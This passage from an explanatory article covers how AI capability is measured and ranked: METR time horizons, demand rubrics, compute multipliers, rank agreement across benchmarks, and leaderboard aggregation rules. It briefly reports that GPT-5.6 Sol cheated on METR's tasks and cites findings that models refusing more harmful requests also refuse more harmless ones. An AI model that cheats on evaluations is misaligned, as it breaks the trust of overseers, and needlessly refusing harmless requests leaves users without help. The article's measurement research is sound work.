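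On some kinds of work, human time is a poor predictor of whether an AI system will succeed, and Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies as evidence. Kwa and Cheng (2025), in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and doubted that the time horizon was a sound measure for those tasks. Mertens and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

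In METR's equation, a weak relationship between human time and success means a small β. If a system's log-odds of success improve by 0.5 on every task, its horizon is multiplied by 2 to the power of 0.5 ÷ β. The same improvement therefore multiplies the horizon by 1.8 when β is 0.6 and by 32 when β is 0.1. An evaluator who reports a multiple of a time horizon should also report how steeply success falls with human time.

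METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons in other domains, and it expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Its tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and AI systems did worse on messier tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data from AI companies on their own research work. At 80% success, the METR-style figures were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Constant factors would not affect the growth rate, but Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. This period is short, and the METR-style figures were estimated from Epoch index scores, not measured. The comparison is stronger evidence that a horizon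 in minutes applies only to a particular kind of work than it is that METR's trend is wrong.

### Where METR's series stands

By early 2026 the best AI systems were nearing the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval runs from slightly above the estimate for Opus 4.5 to more than 13 times that estimate. The evidence that Opus 4.6 had the longer horizon was therefore much better than the evidence that its horizon was 2.45 times as long.

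In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. In June METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks. Its horizon varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR scored the cheating: about 11 hours if it counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were excluded, and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

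METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

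Adding longer tasks lets a test measure longer time horizons, but it again becomes uncertain whether each doubling represents an equal gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October about tasks of up to 30 hours, saw no reason to assume that longer tasks would continue the straight line. The curve could have another flat stretch, where horizons grow quickly with little gain in ability, or a steep one, where horizons seem to stall. Only AI systems' results on the new tasks can show which of these occurs.

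### Task demands scored by rubric

Another anchor is what a task requires instead of how long it takes. Zhou and colleagues wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's minds. Each rubric describes levels from 0, where the task makes no such demand, to 5 and above, with three example questions per level. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

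GPT-4o assigned the levels for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check them, Zhou and colleagues had five people rate a sample and agree on a level for each question. The rank correlations between these agreed levels and GPT-4o's ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the 18 demands and averaged 0.86. This is good evidence that the model and people order the questions similarly, but a rank correlation does not measure the spacing of the levels.

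To measure an AI system's ability on one demand, the evaluator leaves out questions that have a higher level on any other demand. The evaluator then plots the system's success rate on the remaining questions at each level and fits a logistic curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, based on about 3,800 questions.

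Unlike a percentage score, this ability does not depend on how many questions of each level the benchmark contains. Llama answered 62% of those questions correctly. Repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would reduce its score to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not change. Adding different level 5 questions could still change its ability if they were unusually hard in a way the rubric does not measure.

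The method gives a system 18 ability scores instead of one. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four demands will probably fail a question with levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is only 2 and the question requires 4. Such profiles do not always rank one system above another, which is also true of the cognitive diagnostic models that Jo and Wilson describe.

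To test how well the levels predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model for each AI system to estimate the chance of a correct answer from a question's 18 levels and how hard the answer was to guess. They compared these models with alternatives that used numerical representations of the text or fine-tuned language models. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the statistical models separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, and their probabilities were more accurate. On entirely new tasks and benchmarks, they predicted success considerably better than the alternatives.

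These results support answering yes to Nguyen and Fithian's fourth question, about prediction, but not to their fifth, about equal steps. If the levels were renumbered 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, a sufficiently flexible statistical model would predict just as well, and the descriptions of the levels would fit the new numbers equally well.

Zhou and colleagues call their scale absolute, meaning that a system's ability does not depend on which other systems the evaluator tests. Suppes and Zinnes use the term more strictly, for scales such as counts, and this scale is not absolute in that sense. Level 0 means the absence of a demand, but ratios also require equal steps. The prediction results therefore support treating each demand as an ordinal scale with a meaningful zero. An evaluator can say that Llama has an even chance of success somewhere between levels 4 and 5, but the ".3" in 4.3 assumes a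 spacing between levels, and "twice the reasoning ability" would need evidence that the steps are equal. Fitting a shared spline to the levels, as Nguyen and Fithian did with human time, would test whether the steps are equal in log-odds.

One of the 18 demands, called volume, is proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person needs for a task. Zhou and colleagues include it because a test designer can make a question harder by combining many simple ones. Ten easy additions that must all be right are harder than one, but require no more skill at quantitative reasoning. Human working time combines the amount of work with its difficulty, and METR tries to separate them by excluding tasks that people could easily split up. The rubrics measure them separately, but in a unit that means less to most readers than an hour does.

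### Computing power as an anchor

Developers can also express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which they would have to increase training compute for the old method to match the new method's performance. Compute is measured on a ratio scale, so "equivalent to ten times the compute" is meaningful. But the factor depends on where the comparison starts.

Suppose models trained with an old method score 40% with one unit of computing power, 50% with ten and 55% with 100, and a new technique adds five points at every size. For the ten-unit model, the technique is equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power, because the old method needs 100 units to reach 55%. For the one-unit model, it is equivalent to about a threefold increase, if scores rise evenly with the logarithm of computing power between one and ten units. If the old method can never exceed 58%,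 a new model that scores 60% has no compute equivalent. A developer who reports a compute multiplier therefore has to state the size of the original model and the test used for the comparison.

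## Whether the order of models holds from one test to another

Rescaling a benchmark's scores cannot change the order of the models, but switching to another benchmark can. Anyone who chooses a model by its rank on a benchmark assumes that the order also holds for their own tasks. Researchers have tested this assumption by running the same models on many benchmarks. It held up well for image recognition but less well for language models.

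### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Two numbers are in common use for the agreement between rankings. Kendall's tau depends on how many pairs of models come in the same order on both tests:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs.

Spearman's rho depends on how far each model moves. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, n is the number of models and there are no ties, then

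rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)).

Both are 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They use only ranks, so no monotone transformation of the scores affects them. Here are five invented models on three tests:

| Model | Rank on test 1 | Rank on test 2 | Rank on test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
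| E | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Tau with test 1 | | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rho with test 1 | | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Five models form ten pairs. Test 2 reverses two of them (A with B, and D with E), so tau is (8 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.6. Four models move by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and rho is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 0.8. Test 3 also reverses two pairs (A with B, and A with C), which gives the same tau. But A falls two places, and squaring gives larger moves extra weight, so rho is only 0.7.

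Tau is easier to interpret because it converts directly to the share of model pairs that two tests put in opposite orders, which is (1 − tau) ÷ 2. Even a tau of 0.8 means that 10% of pairs are reversed. A tau of 0.6 means that 20% are, and a tau of 0 means that half are, as one would expect from unrelated tests.

### The evidence from image recognition

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that was the main benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. Researchers tuned their models against the same test images for years, raising the suspicion that the models had improved only on those images. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedure closely, taking photographs from the same website and period and paying workers on the same platform to check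 the labels.

Every model did worse on the new images, and most lost 11 to 14 percentage points on the main measure, but the order hardly changed. The top model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place.

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. If tuning to the old images had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had the most earlier results to build on. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, and they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest images they had collected.

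Salaudeen and Hardt later tested whether the order would hold under a much larger change. They built a dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web data to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size, and trained six well-known image-recognition algorithms on it from scratch. The accuracies were very different from those on ImageNet, but the order was the same. Six algorithms have 720 possible orders, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But they form only 15 pairs, and each was a notable advance in its time, so the result is little evidence about models that are nearly equal.

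Moritz Hardt, one of ImageNot's creators, concludes in an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that model rankings replicate between datasets to a surprising degree, although accuracies do not, even when the datasets are similar. He therefore calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of machine learning benchmarks.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give this position a philosophical defence. They treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument whose scores support a conclusion only together with further assumptions, which researchers should state and test. To get from ImageNet scores to "models have become better at image classification", one must make three inferences:

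1. from the test images to other images of the same kind
2. from ImageNet to other image-classification benchmarks
3. from those benchmarks to image classification in general.

The second inference has good support for rankings but fails for accuracies, which drop sharply from one dataset to the next. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore recommend limiting the conclusion to rankings, which they consider enough for tracking engineering progress. The third inference still requires a separate argument. For example, about 20% of ImageNet's images have several plausible labels, but the benchmark accepts only one.

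*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) shows the same pattern for embedding models, which represent texts as lists of numbers. It tested how well they could classify documents that language models had written on assigned subjects. The embedding models ranked in a similar order on passages from real books and on real library records, but their scores differed. Bommarito therefore offers the benchmark for comparing models, not for estimating their accuracy on a library's own catalogue.

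### Why language models are harder to rank

ImageNet came with its own training images, so competing models were usually trained on the same data. Language models learn from huge collections of text that differ between developers and are often secret, so some have been trained on far more material resembling a given test than others. Hardt compares such models to two students, the weaker of whom has crammed for the exam.

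In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. With the models as released, the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks was 0.52. Two benchmarks picked at random therefore have about a 24% chance of putting two randomly picked models in opposite orders.

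Model rankings also differed between benchmarks on similar subjects. The two mathematics tests had a tau of 0.55. Tau was 0.43 between two question-answering tests, NQ-Open, which consists of questions people typed into Google, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Between NQ-Open and WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, tau was −0.11, slightly below the 0 expected for unrelated rankings.

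Zhang and colleagues then gave every model the same preparation before each benchmark by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on that benchmark's practice questions. The average tau rose to 0.76, halving the share of reversed pairs to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A weaker form of preparation, showing each model five solved examples in the prompt, raised the average tau to 0.61.

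Small test sets explain little of the disagreement before fine-tuning. On the ten benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions, the average tau was 0.51 before fine-tuning and 0.80 after. Treating differences that could be due to chance as ties raised the released models' average only to 0.58.

### Agreement within families and among similar models

The average over all 61 models hides large differences between groups. In this table, the percentages are the shares of reversed pairs that follow from each tau:

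| Models compared | Tau as released | Tau after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0.52 (24%) | 0.76 (12%) |
| Qwen family | 0.57 (22%) | 0.79 (11%) |
| Llama family | 0.51 (25%) | 0.65 (18%) |
| Gemma family | 0.43 (29%) | 0.77 (12%) |
| Pythia family | 0.25 (38%) | 0.88 (6%) |
| Yi family | 0.25 (38%) | 0.30 (35%) |
| All models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.19 (41%) | 0.28 (36%) |
| All models with 9 to 10 billion parameters | 0.15 (43%) | 0.43 (29%) |

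After fine-tuning, the Pythia models rank in nearly the same order on every benchmark, but the Yi models do not. The largest Pythia model took about 170 times as much computing power to train as the smallest, while the Yi models differ by less than a factor of two.

Much of the agreement among all 61 models therefore comes from large models beating small ones. That agreement is useful to someone choosing between a large model and a small one, but buyers often choose between models of similar size. For two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a second benchmark reverses the order given by the first about 41% of the time, or 36% after fine-tuning.

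Zhang and colleagues also computed the first principal component of the benchmark scores, which is the weighted sum that accounts for the most variation between models. It accounted for 70% of the variance among the released models, 86% after fine-tuning, and 93% after fine-tuning within the Qwen family. They conclude that a single underlying factor dominates, and it tends to rise with training compute.

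Benchmarks can rank models differently even when one factor explains most of the variance in their scores. Among the fine-tuned Llama models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance, but the order of 18% of model pairs reversed between benchmarks. Shares of variance also depend on how far apart the scores are, so a monotone transformation of the scores could change those shares without changing tau.

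### Potential and performance as released

Fine-tuning could have created the agreement instead of revealing it. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models, before fine-tuning, predicted text from 2025, which was too recent to be in their training data. For base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, the resulting ranking was similar to the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51. The base-model result is good evidence that the agreement reflects something the models already had, though model size probably explains much of the agreement.

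The adjusted ranking measures what Zhang and colleagues call "potential", meaning how well a model does after a standard amount of preparation for the task. The ranking suits a company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own data. For a company that will use a model as released, Zhang and colleagues still recommend testing models directly. If the company's work closely resembles the test, a model that was trained heavily for the test may even be the better choice. Safety evaluators usually need to test the released version too, because fine-tuning can change the behaviour they want to measure.

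The method requires practice questions, which many newer benchmarks do not provide, and permission to fine-tune, which some commercial developers do not readily give. None of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the results do not show how well rankings of today's strongest models would agree after equal preparation.

### Benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 instruction-tuned models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They wanted to compare tests of models as people use them, so they could not fine-tune the models. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, such as reasoning or refusal of harmful requests. They dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings and calculated rho between the rankings on the other 48.

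Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in fairly similar orders. But their rankings often matched those of capability benchmarks with other labels just as closely, so a high rank on a "reasoning" test may show little about a model's reasoning beyond what a "knowledge" test would show.

Safety benchmarks agreed much less. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, rho between two benchmarks with the same label was often close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the tests are badly made, because a concept such as bias may cover several properties that are not correlated. "A is safer than B" may be true on one safety benchmark and false on another with the same label, so an evaluator has to name the test.

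Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Ranking models by how often they refuse harmful requests would therefore put many of them in nearly the opposite order from ranking them by how rarely they refuse harmless ones. Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones are both reasonable goals, and neither ranking measures safety in general.

Individual answers showed the same contrast between capability and safety. Desai and colleagues fitted two Rasch models to each pair of benchmarks, one with a single ability per AI model and one with a separate ability for each benchmark. They compared how well the two predicted answers left out of the fitting. Among pairs with the same label, separate abilities improved predictions nearly three times as much for safety benchmarks as for capability benchmarks.

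Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they are labeled as measuring. In one example of a question from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks.

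### How answer formats change the order

How a test collects and scores answers can affect its ranking of models more than its subject does. Desai and colleagues distinguished multiple-choice questions, written answers that must match a reference exactly, and written answers graded by another language model. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement between rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they only distinguished tests graded by a language model from all others, a shared subject no longer predicted better agreement. Format and subject are hard to separate here because nearly all the refusal benchmarks are graded by a language model. But the one multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like the other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests.

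Formatting can even change the order on a single benchmark. Desai and colleagues compared their results with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmarking project, on 14 benchmarks and three models that both had tested. The average rho between the two sets of results was 0.74 on ten benchmarks and 0.25 on the other four, which require written answers that match a reference exactly. HELM had shown the models solved examples, which made the expected format clear, and Desai and colleagues had not.

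These averages are weak evidence by themselves. With three models and no ties, rho can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two adjacent models in otherwise matching orders lowers it from 1 to 0.5. Desai and colleagues also singled out the four benchmarks because their orders differed from HELM's, so a low average is unsurprising. Besides formatting, the two projects differed in their settings for randomness and in the versions they used of two of the models.

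The models' answers are more convincing evidence. On one of the four benchmarks, the software could not score any of Llama-2-70B's answers. On another, the prompt required a one-word reply, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route, such as "west north". Models that followed the instruction got these questions wrong, and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52. Desai and colleagues also kept HELM's limit of 25 tokens per answer on several of these benchmarks, which cut off models that began with an explanation. A ranking on such a test partly measures which models guessed the expected format, so any report of the ranking should include the prompt and the scoring rule.

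### Near-ties and small samples

Chance alone can reverse the order of two models that are nearly equal. On the original ImageNet test, the top model scored 82.9% and the fourth scored 82.5%, and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped. On the new images both scored 72.2%, but the top model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first. Neither test showed a clear difference between the two models, which a reader who saw only the ranks would miss.

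The number of questions determines how small a difference a test can detect. Suppose two models would answer 80% and 78% of all possible questions correctly, and their errors are independent. On a test of 100 questions, the weaker model scores higher about a third of the time. With 10,000 questions, this happens less than one time in a thousand. In practice, models often fail on the same questions, so comparing their answers question by question usually gives a more precise result than comparing two separate confidence intervals.

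A narrow range of ability makes both problems worse because more pairs of models are close together. This happens at the top of a benchmark that has become too easy. Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks on which the best model led the median one by less than 5% of the possible range of scores, since the order there meant little. They also resampled whole model families instead of single models when calculating confidence intervals for their correlations, to account for similarities between related models.

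### Partial orders and tiers

An evaluator can report only the comparisons that the data support, rather than a full ranking. Zhang and colleagues did this by drawing an arrow from one model to another only if the first was significantly better. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of models have no arrow between them.

Suppose models A to E score 84%, 82%, 80%, 74% and 73% on a test where only differences of at least three points are significant, as is roughly true with 1,400 questions and independent errors. Seven of the ten pairs then have a clear order. The exceptions are A and B, B and C, and D and E. The test was too small to separate the models in these pairs, so they may still differ in ability.

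Tiers are easier to read but lose some information. Here A, B and C could form an upper tier and D and E a lower one. Every model in the upper tier is significantly better than every model in the lower, so this grouping is accurate, but it does not show that A beat C. Moving A into its own tier would show this, but would also imply that A beat B, which the data do not establish. When there are no large gaps between scores, any division into tiers will separate some models that the test could not tell apart.

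The usual 95% standard is also too lenient for a long list. The 61 models in Zhang and colleagues' study form 1,830 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, about 90 pairs would still differ significantly by chance on a given benchmark. An evaluator who wants to rely on every significant difference needs a stricter standard.

Even then, a significant difference on one benchmark accounts only for chance in the selection of that benchmark's questions. Zhang and colleagues aligned the NQ-Open and ARC-Challenge rankings as closely as the confidence intervals allowed and still found substantial disagreements. To claim that model A is better than model B beyond a single test, an evaluator can count the benchmarks on which A was significantly ahead, those on which B was, and those that showed no significant difference.

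## Combining many tests into one ranking

Counting the benchmarks on which model A leads model B compares only two models, so leaderboard designers need a rule for combining results into a single ranking of every model. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) divides such rules into two types. Cardinal systems rank models by their average score across tests. Ordinal systems rank the models on each test and combine only the ranks. Averaging treats a point on one test as worth the same as a point on another. Combining ranks avoids that assumption but ignores how far apart the models scored.

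### How one test can dominate an average

Suppose three models take a coding test and a summarisation test. The last column shows each model's average after the evaluator rescales the summarisation scores so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100.

| Model | Coding | Summarisation | Average | Average after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 65 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 53 | 56.5 | 55 |
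| C | 40 | 56 | 48 | 70 |

The two tests rank the models in opposite orders. The first average ranks them in the same order as the coding test because the coding scores spread over 40 points, while the summarisation scores spread over six. After the summarisation scores are stretched, the average matches the summarisation order instead. An interval scale permits this stretch, so equal steps within each test are not enough to justify an average. The evaluator also has to know how much a step on one test is worth on the other.

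If the evaluator combines ranks instead, all three models tie, with an average rank of 2. This is not obviously better, because if the six-point spread in summarisation is due to chance, noise has cancelled out a real 40-point difference in coding.

The usual rank-based rule in machine learning is the win rate, the share of a model's comparisons with other models, across all tasks, that it wins. The Borda count, an old voting method, counts how many other models a model beats on each task and adds up these counts over all tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two give the same order when no models tie on any task.

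### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

Combining ranks is like holding an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt adapted the theorem to benchmarks. No rank-combining benchmark can meet all four of these conditions:

1. **Non-dictatorship.** No single task determines the combined order regardless of the other tasks.
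2. **Pareto efficiency.** If A ranks above B on every task, A ranks above B overall.
3. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The combined order of A and B depends only on how each task orders A and B, so adding another model cannot change it.
4. **Universality.** The benchmark has at least three tasks and three models, and the rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.

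Win rates meet the first two conditions but fail the third. The theorem doesn't cover averages of raw scores, because they use more than ranks. These averages meet the third condition, since adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages, but they need comparable units. Zhang and Hardt add that without them, a single task can come close to being a dictator, as coding did in the invented example.

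Their example of how win rates fail has nine tasks and three models, here called A, B and C, to which they add a fourth, D:

| Number of tasks | Order of the three models | Order with D added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first, A beats B on six tasks and C on four, for ten wins. B beats A on three tasks and C on seven, also for ten wins. C has seven wins. Zhang and Hardt divide each total by 27, which is nine tasks times three models, counting the model itself. A and B therefore tie with win rates of 10/27, and C has a win rate of 7/27.

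Adding D does not change the order of A, B and C on any task. But B beats D on all nine tasks, and A beats D on only six. B's win rate is now 19/36 and A's is 16/36, so B takes the lead even though A beats B on six of the nine tasks. (Zhang and Hardt print 17/36 for A, which would give the same order.)

An evaluator could instead order each pair by a majority of the tasks, so that D does not affect the order of A and B. But in this example, A beats B by six tasks to three, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by five to four. No ranking agrees with all three results, so pairwise majority meets the third condition but not the fourth.

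### Diversity and sensitivity

Arrow's theorem shows that problems can occur when rankings are combined, but not to what extent they do, so Zhang and Hardt measured two properties of real benchmarks. Diversity is how much the ranking of the models differs between tasks. It is 0 if every task gives the same ranking and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated. Sensitivity is how far the combined ranking can shift after changes that should not affect it.

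For seven benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the correct answers on each task with random ones. On average, this shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order on the task, so it has the same effect as giving the task less weight. They searched for the mixture of random answers that changed the combined ranking most. For eleven benchmarks that combine rankings, they took the top 20% of models and searched for the lower-ranked models that, when added, most changed the order at the top.

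A larger share of model pairs changed order on more diverse benchmarks. The correlation was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that combine ranks. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because if models rank in the same order on every task, no choice of weights can change that order.

OpenLLM, a leaderboard that ranks open models on six varied tasks, had a diversity of 0.82. In the worst case, 54% of the pairs among its top 100 models changed order (a Kendall's tau of −0.08), about as many as in an unrelated ranking. One model moved about 85 places. GLUE, a set of more similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and 11% of its pairs changed order.

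Among the benchmarks that combine ranks, adding weaker models also reordered the top 13 models in HELM's accuracy ranking. On more than half of the eleven benchmarks, at least one model moved at least half the possible distance. The largest figures can come from very few models, though. On one benchmark of 26 image generators, 40% of pairs in the top 20% changed order, but that is four of the ten pairs among five models.

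These are worst cases, found by a search that could randomise about 99% of a task's answers. Randomising that many nearly deletes the task, so it is not really an irrelevant change. When at least half of the answers had to stay correct, the share of reversed pairs on OpenLLM fell from 54% to 13%, although one model still moved about 45 places. This milder test is better evidence about ordinary disagreements over weights, and it still shows that the order on OpenLLM depended on the weights.

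### What leaderboards use now

The experiment reflects benchmarks as they were in 2024, when HELM ranked models by win rate. HELM's newer leaderboards, including the one described in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), use the mean score. HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. MTEB, a benchmark for embedding models, instead uses the Borda count. LMArena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers, fits a Bradley–Terry model. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) objects that this model assumes a chatbot's quality is the same for every user. Epoch AI's index uses item response theory.

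HELM Long Context, which Stanford CRFM published in September 2025, shows how much the choice can matter. It tests 11 models on five tasks with very long inputs. The gap between the best and worst model is 0.35 on one question-answering task but only 0.066 on summarising novels, so the summaries have little influence on the mean. Calculating win rates from the same scores, with a tie counting as half a win, gives a different order:

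| Model | Mean score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 (1st) | 92% (1st) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 (2nd) | 65% (5th) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 (3rd) | 70% (3rd) |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 (4th) | 67% (4th) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 (5th) | 72% (2nd) |

GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick swap places when models are ranked by win rate instead of mean score. Maverick leads on three of the five tasks, but two of those leads are only 0.001 and 0.007, and a win rate gives each the same weight as mini's 0.09 lead on another task. Neither order deserves much confidence, because the four mean scores lie within 0.011 of each other and each task has only 100 questions.

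The choice of rule matters less when the results are clearer. *DashArena* (2026) ranks eight models by the data dashboards they build. Bradley–Terry, a version of it that uses the cumulative normal curve, and plain win rates all gave the same order. Giving every topic equal weight swapped only two models, and their confidence intervals overlapped. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) found that leaderboards for AI agents were less stable. Close ranks were often not enough to establish a winner, and changing the scoring rule could change which system came first.

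A practical advantage of win rates is that they are harder to game than average scores. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a given model on to move it to first place, assuming the training makes it the best model on those tasks. On a suite of 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under win rates and 13 under average scores. One very high score can raise a model's average a lot, but it adds no more to the win rate than any other first place.

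### When a consistent order exists

Arrow's universality condition says that a rule must work for every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Arrow* that real benchmarks do not produce every combination. They look for patterns in the rankings under which pairwise majority always gives a consistent result and meets Arrow's other conditions. In their study, each ranking comes from a different metric, such as accuracy, speed or output length, applied to the same task.

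They first confirmed that the problems are common. In HELM's results for 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, they found sets of three models and three metrics with a majority cycle. When they averaged the ranks, adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects. In world history, for example, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already included, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

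Any one of three patterns is enough to prevent cycles. The first two also require an odd number of metrics.

- **Single-peaked rankings.** The models fit on a line, such as from small to large, so that each metric has one favourite point and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction.
- **Group-separable rankings.** Any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and every metric puts one group entirely above the other. The metrics may disagree about which group is on top.
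- **Distance-restricted rankings.** Any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

The metrics can disagree considerably and still produce single-peaked rankings. On the subject of human aging, for example, accuracy, speed and brevity each favoured a different one of three models. One version of GPT-4 still beat each of the other two models by two metrics to one.

Whether real benchmarks meet the conditions depends mostly on the metrics. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on MMLU. At least one pattern held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the combinations. Rankings were single-peaked in every subject for 99% of the combinations that used only accuracy metrics, but for 33% of those that included speed or length. The 99% figure is unsurprising, since the four accuracy metrics all checked whether an answer matched the reference. Most combinations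 also had only three to five models, and the patterns became rarer as the number of models grew.

The patterns guarantee a consistent majority ranking, but one can exist without them, so an evaluator can also check for cycles directly. On OpenML, another collection of benchmarks, only four of 80 datasets fitted a pattern, but 40 had a consistent majority ranking. On another 21, one model beat every other even though the full ranking contained a cycle. Where no such winner exists, *Beyond Arrow* recommends reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. This gave a shortlist on 18 of the remaining 19 datasets. It would give no shortlist in Zhang and Hardt's nine-task example, because the smallest such group contains every model.

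### Weights and omissions in ImpactBench

Evaluators also have to decide which tests to include and how much weight to give each. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) reported how these choices affected their results. They tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, using 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Positive metrics measure helpful behaviour, such as encouraging a user to reason independently, while negative metrics measure whether the model avoids harmful behaviour, such as encouraging emotional dependence. The judge was GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the ten models.

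The main results give every conversation equal weight, so benchmarks with more metrics count more. Two benchmarks, KORA and the Stanford Taxonomy, supply 183 of the 349 negative metrics. If each benchmark has equal weight instead, their combined share falls from 52% to 8%, and the order on avoiding harm changes:

| Model | Harm avoided, equal weight per conversation | Harm avoided, equal weight per benchmark |
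|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% (5th) | 55.9% (5th) |

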